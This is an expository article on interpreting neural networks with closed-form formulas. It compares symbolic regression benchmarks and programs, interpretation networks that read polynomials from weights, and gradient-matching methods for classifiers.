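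Researchers should also fit the formula on one set of query points and score it on another, because a long formula can match small fluctuations at the points it was fitted to and be wrong between them. Both methods should have access to the distribution that the scoring points come from. Using too few points would handicap symbolic regression unnecessarily, since querying a small network takes very little compute. Marton and colleagues used 5,000 points and found that more did not help much, which they attributed to the networks being close to polynomials.

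For a fair comparison, both methods should be able to express the same functions. Marton and colleagues allowed gplearn only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so that it would return polynomials as the I-Net did. Extra operations would have enlarged the search, and leaving out a necessary one would have made the correct answer impossible to express. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) shows how strongly results can depend on the available functions. Its method trains a network that is itself a formula, then rewrites it in a shorter form using a list of familiar functions. It returned the true formula in 96 of 104 cases where the list held the necessary functions, and in none of the 34 where it did not.

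A formula's error means little without its length. If a strong parsimony penalty holds one method to three terms while the other always returns fifteen, the longer formula has an unfair advantage on error and the shorter one on readability. Comparing errors at equal length, or comparing whole Pareto fronts, avoids this. The comparison also needs a single measure of length, because each program has its own. Even a common node count is only a rough guide to readability. The nested expression $f(g(h(x)))$ has four nodes and $f(x) + h(x)\,g(x)$ has eight, but many people would find the longer one easier to reason about.

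Tuning effort is harder to equalise, since researchers know their own method best and want it to work. Marton and colleagues ran a grid search over gplearn's settings but fixed the parsimony penalty at 0.001, because smaller values often produced formulas too complex to evaluate. This kept the baseline's formulas short regardless of the network. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each method should come with a small set of configurations, perhaps four, and that testers should try each for at most an hour. The set would always include the default settings, which sometimes beat the tuned ones.

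A fair comparison of speed should report both the time per network and the preparation time. In the I-Net tests, gplearn took about 160 seconds per network and the I-Net took about 0.003 seconds, but the I-Net first had to learn from 45,000 trained networks. If that preparation took 100 hours, for example, the I-Net would save time overall only after about 2,250 networks. The comparison favours the I-Net if it leaves out the preparation, and symbolic regression if it counts all the preparation against a single network.

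Finally, the error should be compared with that of a constant prediction. For the network from the previous section, which computes roughly $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$, the formula $x_0x_1$ has a mean squared error of 0.084, while always predicting 0.5, the network's average output, gives 0.112. R-squared includes this comparison, and the formula scores only 0.25. Averaging raw errors over many networks is also misleading, because the networks with the widest range of outputs dominate the average. But when a network's output barely varies, R-squared divides by a tiny spread, which can turn a harmless error into a large negative score. The median R-squared over networks, or the share of networks above a threshold, is therefore safer than the mean.

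### The program matters

Programs that carry out much the same search can differ greatly in speed. In *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), Operon took between one and four seconds on average, while Tiny-GP, a small genetic programming system in pure Python, took between 200 and 330 on the same datasets. gplearn is also a Python program, so its 160 seconds in the I-Net tests may be due more to its implementation than to symbolic regression itself. If a faster program needed two seconds on those networks, the I-Net's speed advantage would fall from about 53,000 times to about 700. That would still be large, but two seconds is fast enough for most purposes.

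Unlike PySR, gplearn has no numerical optimiser for constants, so it has to find the right values through random changes. The effect shows in the formula Marton and colleagues print for one 15-input network, where every coefficient is exactly 1.

Equal time limits don't ensure a fair comparison, because programs use hardware differently. *GPU-Accelerated Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Beagle Framework* (2026) describes a test that gave a GPU system and PySR the same 10 or 30 minutes on 100 physics formulas, but unequal computing power, with PySR running on four processor cores. Gao and colleagues ran MorphingNet as 16 parallel jobs and Operon with four threads. MorphingNet finished 3.3 times faster on tables of 10,000 rows and 4.9 times faster on tables of 100,000 rows, so the two programs were about equally fast per core.

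### What the benchmarks found

Most of the evidence on which program to choose comes from SRBench. In *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) ran 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine learning methods on 252 problems, ten times each. The table shows the share of the 130 problems with known formulas on which each method reached an R-squared above 0.999, with no noise in the data and with two levels of added noise. It also includes MorphingNet, from October 2026, for comparison.

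| Method | No noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet | 97% | 96% | 70% |
| MRGP | 88% | 83% | 3% |
| Operon | 85% | 85% | 68% |
| SBP-GP | 75% | 74% | 50% |
| AI Feynman | 74% | 69% | 12% |
| GP-GOMEA | 71% | 72% | 67% |

All of the older methods here except AI Feynman use genetic programming. The ranking depends heavily on noise: MRGP is the best of the older methods without it and nearly useless with it. Outputs recorded from a network have no noise, so the "No noise" figures are the most relevant to explaining networks. La Cava and colleagues also tested gplearn, which was clearly less accurate than Operon, but they did not test PySR.

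The ranking soon changed when Landajuela, Lee and colleagues combined five search strategies, including genetic programming and a pretrained transformer, into one system called uDSR (*A Unified Framework for Deep Symbolic Regression*). On the problems with known formulas, uDSR took first place for both accuracy and recovery.

*SRBench++*, by de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, describes a 2022 symbolic regression competition that included PySR. The organisers kept the tasks secret and gave every entrant the same time limits, one hour for tables of up to 1,000 rows and ten hours for up to 10,000. They disqualified two methods for doing no better than linear regression. On the synthetic tasks, they scored entrants on a combination of accuracy, simplicity and a measure specific to each task. The commercial program QLattice came first, PySR second and uDSR third, but the differences among the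 top five were not statistically significant. Operon produced the most accurate formulas and PySR the simplest.

The 2025 edition of SRBench tests many more methods than the earlier edition, on fewer datasets. Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods, including gplearn, PySR and Operon, 30 times on each of 24 datasets. Each method had up to six hours for tuning and one for the final run, on a single processor core. The single-core limit probably hurts PySR, which can spread its populations over many cores. No method was best on every dataset, and even FFX, a simple program that fits a sparse weighted sum from a fixed list of functions, was the most accurate on one. On the twelve datasets without a reference formula, the genetic programming systems Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD were among the highest scorers. Most of the leading methods optimise their constants numerically.

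Aldeia and colleagues scored each method by its best run out of 30, which favors methods whose results vary a lot between runs. Someone who runs a baseline once per network should expect worse results. The testers were also not neutral, since Aldeia developed Brush further in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), and Cranmer, a co-author of the benchmark, created PySR. They published their code and results, so others can check them.

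The 2025 edition is still current. On its *SRBench* page, Cava Lab asks researchers to choose baselines from that edition and stop using the 2021 tables, and lists two newer methods that await testing. MorphingNet's lead in the table above is over those 2021 scores. Gao and colleagues also ran several programs on eight noise-free problems. The median normalised error was 0.0000079 for the better version of MorphingNet, 0.000039 for Brush, 0.000097 for Operon and 0.0024 for PySR. In their speed tests, PySR was roughly 10 to 100 times slower than Operon.

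These gaps matter less when the goal is to explain a network. If the errors are fractions of the output's standard deviation, PySR's 0.0024 corresponds to an R-squared above 0.9999, which is far closer than most short formulas will come to a real network. Either Operon or PySR would therefore be a sound baseline in 2026. Operon is the better choice when there are hundreds of networks to explain, and PySR is better when short formulas matter most. Beating gplearn alone doesn't show that a new method is better than symbolic regression.

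### Three meanings of success

A benchmark can measure both how low a method's error is and whether it recovers the true formula. In a 2021 benchmark, AI Feynman reached an R-squared above 0.999 on 74% of the noise-free problems but recovered the true formula on only 53%. GP-GOMEA reached that accuracy on 71% and recovered the formula on 27%.

Recovery here means finding the same formula, up to algebraic rearrangement. The 2022 competition also accepted answers that differed from the truth only by an added constant or a constant factor. For the target $0.4x_1x_2 - 1.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 + 1$, a program called Bingo returned $0.4(x_1 + 6.25)(x_2 - 3.75) + 10.37$, which expands to the target apart from a rounding error of 0.005 in the constant. If the truth is $x^2$, however, the answer $2x^2 + 1$ fails because it differs by both a factor and a constant. The check can also miss correct answers, because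 it relies on software that doesn't always recognise when two formulas are equivalent. No entrant recovered either of the two harder targets of the four.

Recovery was even rarer on the twelve scientific datasets of 2025, where Aldeia and colleagues credit only one method with recovering one known law. Part of the reason may be that they rescaled all variables before the search. This turns a plain power such as $a^{1.5}$ into a power of a shifted variable, which is longer and harder to find. The one recovered law, Leavitt's relation for the brightness of pulsating stars, is linear in the variable supplied and remains linear after rescaling.

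For Kepler's law, which links a planet's distance $a$ from the sun to the length of its year, the formula closest to the known law was $1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78$. Its R-squared rounds to 1.00 on data from six planets. But tanh levels off, so the formula implies that no planet's year can exceed 2.76 in the rescaled units, whereas in the true law the year grows without limit as distance increases.

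That is the third kind of failure, wrong behaviour outside the sampled region. De Franca and colleagues tested for it with the function $\mathrm{erf}(0.22x) + 0.17\sin(5.5x)$, where erf is a smooth step from −1 to 1. The programs were fitted on inputs from −15 to 15, then tested on inputs from 15 to 40. R-squared was often negative, even with little noise, and most programs recovered the step but not the sine.

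Even good data cannot rule out a formula that fits within the range of the data but is wrong outside it, as Gao and colleagues explain. Adding $0.001x^{20}$ to any formula that fits on the interval from −1 to 1 changes its value by at most 0.001 inside the interval, but by about 1,049 at $x = 2$. Both formulas fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires a preference for the shorter one or some outside knowledge.

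A trained network changes the problem in two ways. It gives an output for every input, so an investigator can query it outside the region used to fit the formula and see where the formula fails. It also usually has no short exact formula of its own, so a recovery score can only refer to the target function.

Far from the training data, a formula that recovers the target function can differ greatly from the network's output, as with the toy network earlier. A ReLU network's output eventually changes at a constant rate along any straight line leading outwards, while a cubic polynomial keeps getting steeper.

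## How does it compare with a network trained to read formulas from weights?

Symbolic regression starts a new search for every network, whereas an I-Net does nearly all the work in advance and can then turn a new network's weights into a formula without querying the network. Bartelt and colleagues introduced I-Nets in 2020, and Marton and colleagues tested them against symbolic regression in 2022. No later study appears to have repeated that test, so most of what is known about how the two methods compare comes from the 2022 study.

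### Training on networks instead of data

An I-Net needs tens of thousands of example networks with identical architecture, and nobody has such a collection lying around. Marton and colleagues manufactured one. They chose a family of functions, polynomials with a fixed number of terms $s$ and a degree of at most three, and then repeated these steps 45,000 times:

1. Draw a random polynomial from the family. The $s$ terms come from the list of all possible terms, without repeats, and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1.
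2. Draw 5,000 input points with every variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compute the polynomial's value at each.
3. Train a small network on these points, and keep its weights and biases.

The I-Net takes the weights and biases of one small network as its input, always in the same order, and outputs the numbers that describe a polynomial. Its training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\lambda_i(x_j) - g_i(x_j)\right|$$

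Here $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th small network, $g_i$ is the polynomial that the I-Net outputs for it, $N$ is the number of small networks and $M$ is 500. The inner sum is the mean absolute error between $\lambda_i$ and $g_i$. Training keeps the small networks fixed and adjusts the I-Net's weights to bring its polynomials closer to those networks.

The random polynomial from step 1 does not appear in this loss, so Marton and colleagues did not have to supply a correct formula for any network. The 2020 version used the target polynomial in place of $\lambda_i$.

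Reading a formula from weights is hard because many different lists of weights give the same function. The toy network from earlier, $0.5\max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 0.5)$, has two hidden units, and swapping them reorders the weights without changing any output. Doubling the weight into the first unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves the outputs unchanged, since $0.25\max(0, 2x)$ equals $0.5\max(0, x)$. A network with 75 hidden units has more than $10^{109}$ orderings. The 2022 I-Net was an ordinary network with four hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048, 1,024 and 512 units. Nothing in that design guarantees the same formula for two equivalent lists, so it had to learn the equivalence from examples. For 15 inputs, these layer sizes imply about 22.5 million parameters, to read networks that have 1,276 parameters each.

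### Writing a polynomial as a list of numbers

A network's output is a list of fixed length, so the formula has to take that form too. The obvious way is to number every possible term and list a coefficient for each. Two variables and a degree of at most three allow ten terms:

| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0^3$ | $x_0^2x_1$ | $x_0^2$ | $x_0x_1^2$ | $x_0x_1$ | $x_0$ | $x_1^3$ | $x_1^2$ | $x_1$ | 1 |

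In this scheme the polynomial $x_0x_1 + 0.5x_0$ is the list (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). With 15 variables the list has 816 entries, and for a 15-term polynomial 801 of them should be zero. Ordinary network outputs are rarely exactly zero, so the network would produce an unreadable polynomial with hundreds of tiny coefficients.

Marton and colleagues instead had the I-Net output only the coefficients that matter, together with the numbers of the terms they belong to. The example shrinks to the coefficients (1, 0.5) and the term numbers (4, 5). The coefficients are ordinary outputs, but the term numbers are labels, so a prediction of 4.5 would mean nothing. For each term in the formula, the I-Net therefore has one output per entry in the list of possible terms. A softmax function turns these outputs into positive values that add up to 1, and the largest value marks the chosen term. A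 formula with 15 terms out of a possible 816 takes 15 + 15 × 816 = 12,255 outputs.

An I-Net's architecture fixes the number of terms in its formula, so one built for 15 terms returns 15 even when three would be enough to describe the network.

### The 2020 experiments

Bartelt and colleagues tried the method on two families of functions with four, five and six variables. One was Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all true or false. The I-Net had one output for each combination of inputs, and a value above 0.5 meant it predicted that the function returns true for that combination. It got every combination right with four and five variables, and 88% right with six, compared with 50% for guessing. Six variables give 64 combinations, so it got about eight wrong per function on average.

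Boolean functions are also a case where reading the weights gains little if the aim is to describe the network itself. Anyone with query access can run the network on all 64 combinations of true-or-false inputs and see its complete behaviour on them. The I-Net could improve on that only in recovering the target function, which was what Bartelt and colleagues wanted.

The other family was cubic polynomials with every term present, coefficients between −10 and 10, and inputs between −1 and 1. The I-Net's mean absolute error against the target was 2.43 with four variables, 3.47 with five and 4.91 with six. Bartelt and colleagues compared this with polynomials whose coefficients they drew at random, which had errors of 14.94, 16.55 and 18.97. This is a very weak baseline, because the difference between two independent random polynomials varies about $\sqrt2$ times as much as either one, so always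 predicting zero would have given errors of roughly 11, 12 and 13. The I-Net's errors are well below these too, but its relative advantage shrinks as variables are added. The study did not include symbolic regression.

### The 2022 comparison

For the 2022 test, Marton and colleagues used three settings, with 5, 10 and 15 inputs. The target polynomials had as many terms as inputs, and the networks had 25, 50 and 75 hidden units, respectively. For each setting, they trained a separate I-Net on 45,000 networks and used 100 new networks for the test.

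The comparison used gplearn to run symbolic regression on the same 100 networks. For each network, gplearn fitted a formula to 5,000 points using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, with a population of 5,000 formulas and up to 100 generations. A rule added to gplearn stopped the search when it no longer improved, and each run was limited to an hour.

Symbolic regression had the lower mean error with 5 and 10 inputs, but the difference was small with 15. The I-Net's errors varied much more from network to network. It beat symbolic regression on some networks, but on others its formula was far from the network's output, which raised its mean error. Marton and colleagues suspect that a larger, more varied training set and a better architecture would improve the I-Net. They ran everything with only one random seed because training the networks took so long.

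gplearn's 160 seconds per network and the I-Net's 0.003 seconds did not grow noticeably with the number of inputs. For gplearn, that was because its formulas stayed about the same length.

Marton and colleagues print formulas for one arbitrarily chosen network per setting, and these show how different the two methods' answers were. The coefficients here have two decimals, and the errors are mean absolute errors against the network.

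| Inputs | I-Net formula | Error | gplearn formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $-0.07x_0x_1x_4 + 0.51x_1x_2 - 0.22x_1x_4 - 0.43x_2x_4^2 + 0.09x_3^2x_4$ | 0.0068 | $0.22x_2^2 + 0.44x_1x_2 - 0.65x_2x_4$ | 0.0373 |
| 10 | $0.18x_0^2x_3 - 0.29x_0x_3x_4 - 0.50x_0x_5x_6 - 0.36x_1^2 + 0.03x_1x_3x_8 - 0.18x_2x_3 + 0.12x_3^2 - 0.07x_3x_6x_7 - 0.33x_6^2 - 0.37x_6x_8$ | 0.1436 | $-x_1x_5x_9 - 0.64x_6$ | 0.1371 |
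| 15 | $0.07x_0^3 + 0.66x_0x_2x_8 + 0.06x_0x_7x_{13} + 0.08x_0x_{10} + 0.14x_1^2x_3 - 0.04x_2x_3 - 0.18x_2x_9x_{13} + 0.22x_2x_{13}x_{14} + 0.52x_3^2x_{11} + 0.04x_4 + 0.17x_6x_7x_{12} - 0.06x_6x_{12}x_{14} + 0.23x_7x_8x_9 + 0.22x_9x_{10}x_{14} + 0.20x_9x_{11}x_{14}$ | 0.1971 | $x_3x_8 + x_1x_5x_7x_{11} + x_1x_5x_7x_{14}$ | 0.1498 |

These examples do not follow the averages. The I-Net is far better on the 5-input network, although gplearn had the lower mean error in that setting. On the 10-input network the errors are almost equal, but gplearn's formula is easier to read because it has two terms and the I-Net's has ten.

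The two formulas for a network also differ in which inputs they include. With 10 inputs, $x_9$ appears in gplearn's formula but not in the I-Net's. With 15 inputs, $x_5$ appears in two of gplearn's three terms but not in the I-Net's formula. At least one formula in each pair must be misleading about which inputs matter, and we can't tell which from the errors alone.

In a separate test, Marton and colleagues added random errors to the target values used to train the small networks, scaled to 10%, 20% and 30% of the range of the outputs. They then applied the same I-Nets as before, which had been trained only on networks that learned from clean data. The mean error hardly changed, which is encouraging for real use, where data are noisy. However, the I-Net's own errors may have been large enough to hide a moderate effect. If its formula typically misses a clean network by 0.2, and noise moves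 the network by an unrelated 0.05, the two combine to $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.05^2}$, or about 0.21. Marton and colleagues give no symbolic regression results for the noisy networks, so the test doesn't show which method handles noise better.

### How good were either method's formulas?

Marton and colleagues do not report the error of a constant prediction, which makes the size of the errors hard to judge, but it can be estimated from how they generate the polynomials. A coefficient drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, so the variance of a polynomial's output is, on average, $s/3$ times the variance of a typical term. Averaging over all possible terms gives standard deviations of about 0.29, 0.35 and 0.41 for 5, 10 and 15 inputs. If the outputs have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the best constant has a mean absolute error of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a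 little over 0.2 with 5 inputs, just under 0.3 with 10 and just over 0.3 with 15.

By that measure, the I-Net's formula for the printed 15-input network removes only about a third of the error of a constant, and gplearn's removes about half, which correspond to R-squared values of very roughly 0.6 and 0.8. This is only a rough guide, because a particular network may have a wider or narrower spread than the average. Still, a surrogate at that level gets the network's broad tendency right and many of its individual outputs wrong. On the 5-input network, by contrast, the I-Net's error is 0.0068, and its formula is close to a full description.

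### How strong was the symbolic regression?

The test conditions helped the I-Net in several ways. The exact test polynomials were new to it, but its 45,000 training networks had learned polynomials generated in the same way, with the same number of terms, range of coefficients and spread of inputs. Its output was also restricted to polynomials with the right degree and number of terms, while gplearn searched many formulas that could not have been right, including ones with fourth-degree terms, like its answer for the 15-input network.

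gplearn was also a weak choice of program, and the printed formulas show one reason. With four decimals, the coefficients for the 5-input network are 0.2180, 0.4360 and −0.6540, which are exactly one, two and minus three times 0.2180. The search had found a single useful constant and built the rest by adding and subtracting copies of it:

$$0.218\,x_2\,(x_2 + 2x_1 - 3x_4)$$

The 10-input formula also has just one constant other than 1, and the 15-input formula has none. The products of four variables in the 15-input formula may have been a substitute for small coefficients, since a product of four numbers spread between 0 and 1 averages 1/16. A program that fits its constants numerically, as PySR and Operon do, would not need this substitute and would probably have come closer to the networks than gplearn did. Linear scaling, a much older method that Aldeia and colleagues describe, would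 also have helped. It multiplies each candidate by the best factor and adds the best constant before measuring the error.

The parsimony penalty made the results worse. Marton and colleagues call their value of 0.001 high and credit it with keeping the formulas short, but according to gplearn's *API reference* it is the default. Whether it is high depends on the scale of the errors. When gplearn chooses which formulas to copy, it adds 0.001 to a formula's error for every node. A new cubic term with its own coefficient, such as $+\,0.4x_1x_2x_3$, adds eight nodes, so it has to lower the mean absolute error by more than 0.008 to improve the formula's score. In the 15-input setting, adding one average term of the target with exactly the right coefficient lowers the error by about 0.011 at the start of the search. With a poor coefficient, a correct term would often lower the error by less than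 0.008, and the search would tend to discard it.

Even with the penalty, the correct 15-term cubic polynomial would have scored better than gplearn's three-term formula if the search had reached it. The polynomial has at most 119 nodes, which adds 0.119 to an error near zero. gplearn's formula has 19 nodes as printed, and its error and penalty total about 0.169. But most steps toward the full polynomial barely improved the score. This may also explain why the gap between the methods narrowed at 15 inputs, where the targets had grown to 15 terms and gplearn still returned two or three.

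The number of query points was probably not a handicap, since a larger sample had not improved gplearn's results. PySR also managed with few points in a small side test in *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), recovering 96.5% of 40 physics formulas from five samples per dimension and all of them from 80.

Those points almost certainly came from the same range as the small networks' training inputs, which were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Symbolic regression would not always have that advantage. The I-Net's training loss used the same range. So although Marton and colleagues present the I-Net as a method for networks whose training data is unavailable, this test did not put either method in that situation.

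### When the preparation pays off

The I-Net is fast to use, but preparing it takes a lot of computation. If training one small network takes $t$ seconds, training the 45,000 networks for one setting takes $45{,}000t$ seconds. In that time, gplearn could have explained $45{,}000t/160 \approx 281t$ networks at 160 seconds each. If $t = 20$, the I-Net breaks even after about 5,600 explanations, not counting its own training. Against a faster symbolic regression program that needed two seconds per network, it would break even after 450,000. Running the preparation on many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

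Few people have thousands of different networks with the same architecture and the same kind of target, but one network that keeps changing can supply thousands of versions to explain. Marton and colleagues have in mind online learning, where a network keeps training as new data arrive and its owner wants to notice when it adapts to a change or forgets something it learned. The architecture stays the same, so one I-Net can explain every version. An owner who wanted a new formula every second would pass 5,600 explanations in about an hour and a half, and a search that takes 160 seconds would be too slow.

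The user can also combine the two methods. After the I-Net returns a formula, the user can measure the formula's error against the network at a few hundred points, which takes almost no time for networks this small. That would catch the failures that pulled down the I-Net's average. The user could then run symbolic regression on those networks, perhaps with the I-Net's formula as one of the starting guesses.

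### What later work adds

Reviewers of the 2022 paper asked for more datasets and asked how well polynomials could explain a strongly nonlinear network. Marton and colleagues replied that they had generated their data to cover reasonable cases, and left a real-world evaluation to later work. By the time they did that evaluation in 2024, they had switched to classification networks and decision trees and no longer included symbolic regression as a baseline.

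Other researchers have since trained systems to read weights, including fine-tuned language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) surveys these systems, but none of the work it covers compares an I-Net with symbolic regression. The 2022 result therefore still stands. A dated symbolic regression program that did not fit constants numerically was more faithful on average than the I-Net in two of three settings, but the I-Net was vastly faster.

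### Can a formula contain what nobody queried?

Bartelt and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for preferring weights to queries. A surrogate fitted to queries can only reflect the answers to those queries, so it will lack anything they missed, whereas the weights determine the network's output everywhere. Marton and colleagues similarly call the weights a complete description of the function and samples an incomplete one.

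The claim about queries is easy to verify. Take the toy network and add three hidden units that compute

$$2000\left[\max(0, x - 0.3) - 2\max(0, x - 0.3005) + \max(0, x - 0.301)\right]$$

This is zero except between 0.300 and 0.301, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If no query lands in that interval, the recorded table is the same with or without the bump, and symbolic regression cannot distinguish the two networks. A thousand random queries between 0 and 1 would miss the interval about 37% of the time. The gaps are far larger with more inputs. Splitting each of 15 inputs into a lower and an upper half gives 32,768 regions, and 5,000 queries leave at least about 85% of them empty.

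An I-Net's formula would not necessarily contain the bump. The information is in the weights, but a short cubic polynomial cannot express a spike that narrow. Training would not have taught the I-Net to detect one either, because its loss compares each small network with its polynomial at only 500 sampled points, and none of those networks had learned a function with a spike. Sampling still determines which features the I-Net learns to detect, but it happens during training rather than when someone asks for an explanation.

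The claim about queries also has an exception when the investigator knows what family a function belongs to, because a limited number of queries can then determine the function everywhere. A cubic polynomial in 15 variables has 816 coefficients, so 816 well-chosen queries give enough linear equations to determine it. The networks in the 2022 test were close to such polynomials, which helps to explain why 5,000 queries were enough. Researchers are still studying whether something similar holds for neural networks in general. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when the responses to input queries are enough to identify a network's function, counting the activity of hidden units as well as the final outputs. Observing hidden units requires more than query access, but anyone who has the weights can do it.

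Access to the internals may matter more for speed than for information. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that provably turns a neural network into a decision tree in polynomial time. By using the network's internal structure, it runs faster than the best known algorithms that learn trees from data or queries. But it applies only to networks that implicitly compute a decision tree, and it assumes that their hidden layers represent the tree's intermediate steps linearly. A given network may not meet these conditions.

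An I-Net has its own weakness, since it can do poorly on networks unlike those it was trained on. Marton and colleagues compared I-Nets for decision trees that differed only in how their training networks were generated. On eight real datasets, the 2022 method, which used evenly spread inputs and targets from a single family, gave an average fidelity of 51%, while a method with more varied data gave 86%.

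## Does a formula that fits show what the network has learned?

The comparisons so far have scored a formula by how closely its outputs match the network's. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, argues that copying a network's outputs is not the same as interpreting it, because the copy may rely on different features of the input. For example, a classifier could separate people from dogs by detecting either tails or fur, and both methods would give the same answers on ordinary photographs.

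Classifiers also have a second problem. A network that sorts inputs into two classes usually ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability. Wetzel supposes that the rest of the network computes something of the form

$$\lambda(x) = \phi(q(x))$$

where $q$ is a quantity that a person could read and $\phi$ is a one-variable function that reshapes it. Training mainly pushes each example to the correct side of a threshold, so it leaves the shape of $\phi$ largely to chance.

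Suppose $q$ is $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$, the five-node formula from earlier, and training happens to produce $\phi(q) = 5q^3 + q$. The network's output, written as $q(5q^2 + 1)$, then has 21 nodes. Symbolic regression on the outputs has to find all 21, although the classes depend only on $q$, which has five.

### Matching directions instead of values

A contour map shows why the hidden quantity is still recoverable. Relabelling the heights on the map without changing their order leaves the contour lines and the uphill direction at every point unchanged. Replacing $q$ with $\phi(q)$ is a relabelling of this kind.

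The gradient $\nabla\lambda$ lists how fast the output changes per unit of each input, and it points uphill. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\lambda(x) = \phi'(q(x))\,\nabla q(x)$$

so the two gradients differ only by a factor, which is positive if $\phi$ is increasing. In the example, at $x_0 = 0.4$ and $x_1 = 0.3$, the gradient of $q$ is (0.8, 0.4) and the gradient of $\lambda$ is about (2.03, 1.01). Dividing each by its length gives (0.89, 0.45) both times.

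Wetzel therefore changes what the search tries to match. After training a network, the method removes the final sigmoid and computes the gradient at each data point. It skips points where the network's probability is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. PySR's search engine then looks for a formula $g$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left\lVert \frac{\nabla\lambda(x_i)}{\lVert\nabla\lambda(x_i)\rVert} - \frac{\nabla g(x_i)}{\lVert\nabla g(x_i)\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

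Each term is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 2 when they are perpendicular and 4 when they are opposite. The terms do not depend on the size of the output or the position of the threshold, so the user has to fit $\phi$ or the threshold afterwards, which is much easier because it involves only one variable.

Wetzel also offers a proof of the converse, that two functions whose gradients point the same way everywhere contain the same information, but the proof needs a further condition. Let $q(x) = x^2$ between −1 and 1, and let $\lambda(x)$ be $x^2$ for negative $x$ and $2x^2$ for positive $x$. The slopes always have the same sign and are both zero at $x = 0$. But $q$ is 1 at both ends of the interval, while $\lambda$ is 1 at one end and 2 at the other, so no function $\phi$ turns $q$ into $\lambda$. The converse can fail in this way when a contour consists of separate pieces, such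 as the points −1 and 1 here. A perfect match of directions is therefore good evidence that the formula and the network contain the same information, but the user should still plot the network's output against the formula to see whether the points fall on a single curve.

The method needs more access than ordinary symbolic regression because it uses gradients. An investigator who has the weights can compute them easily. One who can only query the system can estimate them by changing one input at a time if it returns a precise probability, but not if it returns only the class. Wetzel also found that ReLU units cause numerical problems, because the slope jumps where a unit switches on, and recommends a smoother alternative. An investigator who receives a finished ReLU network cannot make that change.

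### Where copying picks the wrong quantity

Wetzel trained networks on classes defined by known rules, with 10,000 points per rule, and compared two ways of searching for a formula. One matched the networks' gradients. The other, called symbolic classification, fitted a formula to the class labels without using the networks.

| Rule for the first class | Matching gradients | Fitting the labels |
|---|---|---|
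| $x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 > 1$ | found | found |
| $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2 > 5$ | linear approximation | not found |
| $x_1^2 + \sin(x_2 + x_3) > 1$ | found | found |
| $e^{x_1 - x_2} - \pi x_3 > 1$ | found, after a transformation | found |
| $x_1e^{-(x_2^2 + x_3^2)/2} > 0.2$ | found | not found |
| $x_1x_2/\big((x_3 - x_4)^2 + (x_5 - x_6)^2\big) > 1$ | subtraction instead of division | not found |

For the last row, the search returned $x_1x_2 - \big((x_3 - x_4)^2 + (x_5 - x_6)^2\big)$, which Wetzel counts as an approximation. But this formula draws the same boundary as the rule, because a ratio of positive numbers is above 1 exactly when their difference is above 0. The labels therefore don't show which version is right, and the network may well have learned something closer to the subtraction.

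The fifth rule shows that choosing the right formula remains a problem. The correct formula was on the Pareto front, but in a flat stretch where extra length reduced the error only slightly, so a selection method based on the steepest drop in error could miss it.

In a seventh test, which addresses the objection, Wetzel kept only points where $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ were both above 1 or both below 1, so either product alone was enough to separate the classes. Symbolic classification returned $x_1x_2$, but gradient matching returned $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and a plot confirmed that the network's output closely followed this sum but neither product alone.

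This shows that a formula can classify the data well while relying on a different quantity from the network. It is weaker evidence against symbolic regression on a network's outputs, because $x_1x_2$ was fitted to the labels. Symbolic regression on the network's output before the sigmoid would have had to reproduce numbers that depend on both products, so it would probably have rejected $x_1x_2$. Querying the network outside the training distribution would also help distinguish the formulas. If the network's threshold is near 2, as the symmetry of the problem suggests, the two formulas put an input with products of 1.5 and 0.2 in different classes. The objection is strongest when an investigator sees only class labels for inputs like the training examples.

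The idea also applies beyond classifiers. For a network that outputs a number, a user can find $q$ from the gradients and then run an ordinary one-variable search for $\phi$. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2024) applies the idea to single units inside networks trained to compare pairs of inputs. This approach works less well when a network spreads a quantity over several units, since each search covers only one unit.

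### Five samples, five laws

A formula that fits can be hard to interpret if it changes from one sample to the next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance.

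The network did not output forces, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force. They then applied it to five random samples of solar systems and ran PySR on each set of predictions, with $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ as inputs. PySR returned five different formulas, including $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$ and $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$, each up to a constant factor. As a control, they trained a model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR returned Newton's law from that model's predictions for every sample, so the search could find it.

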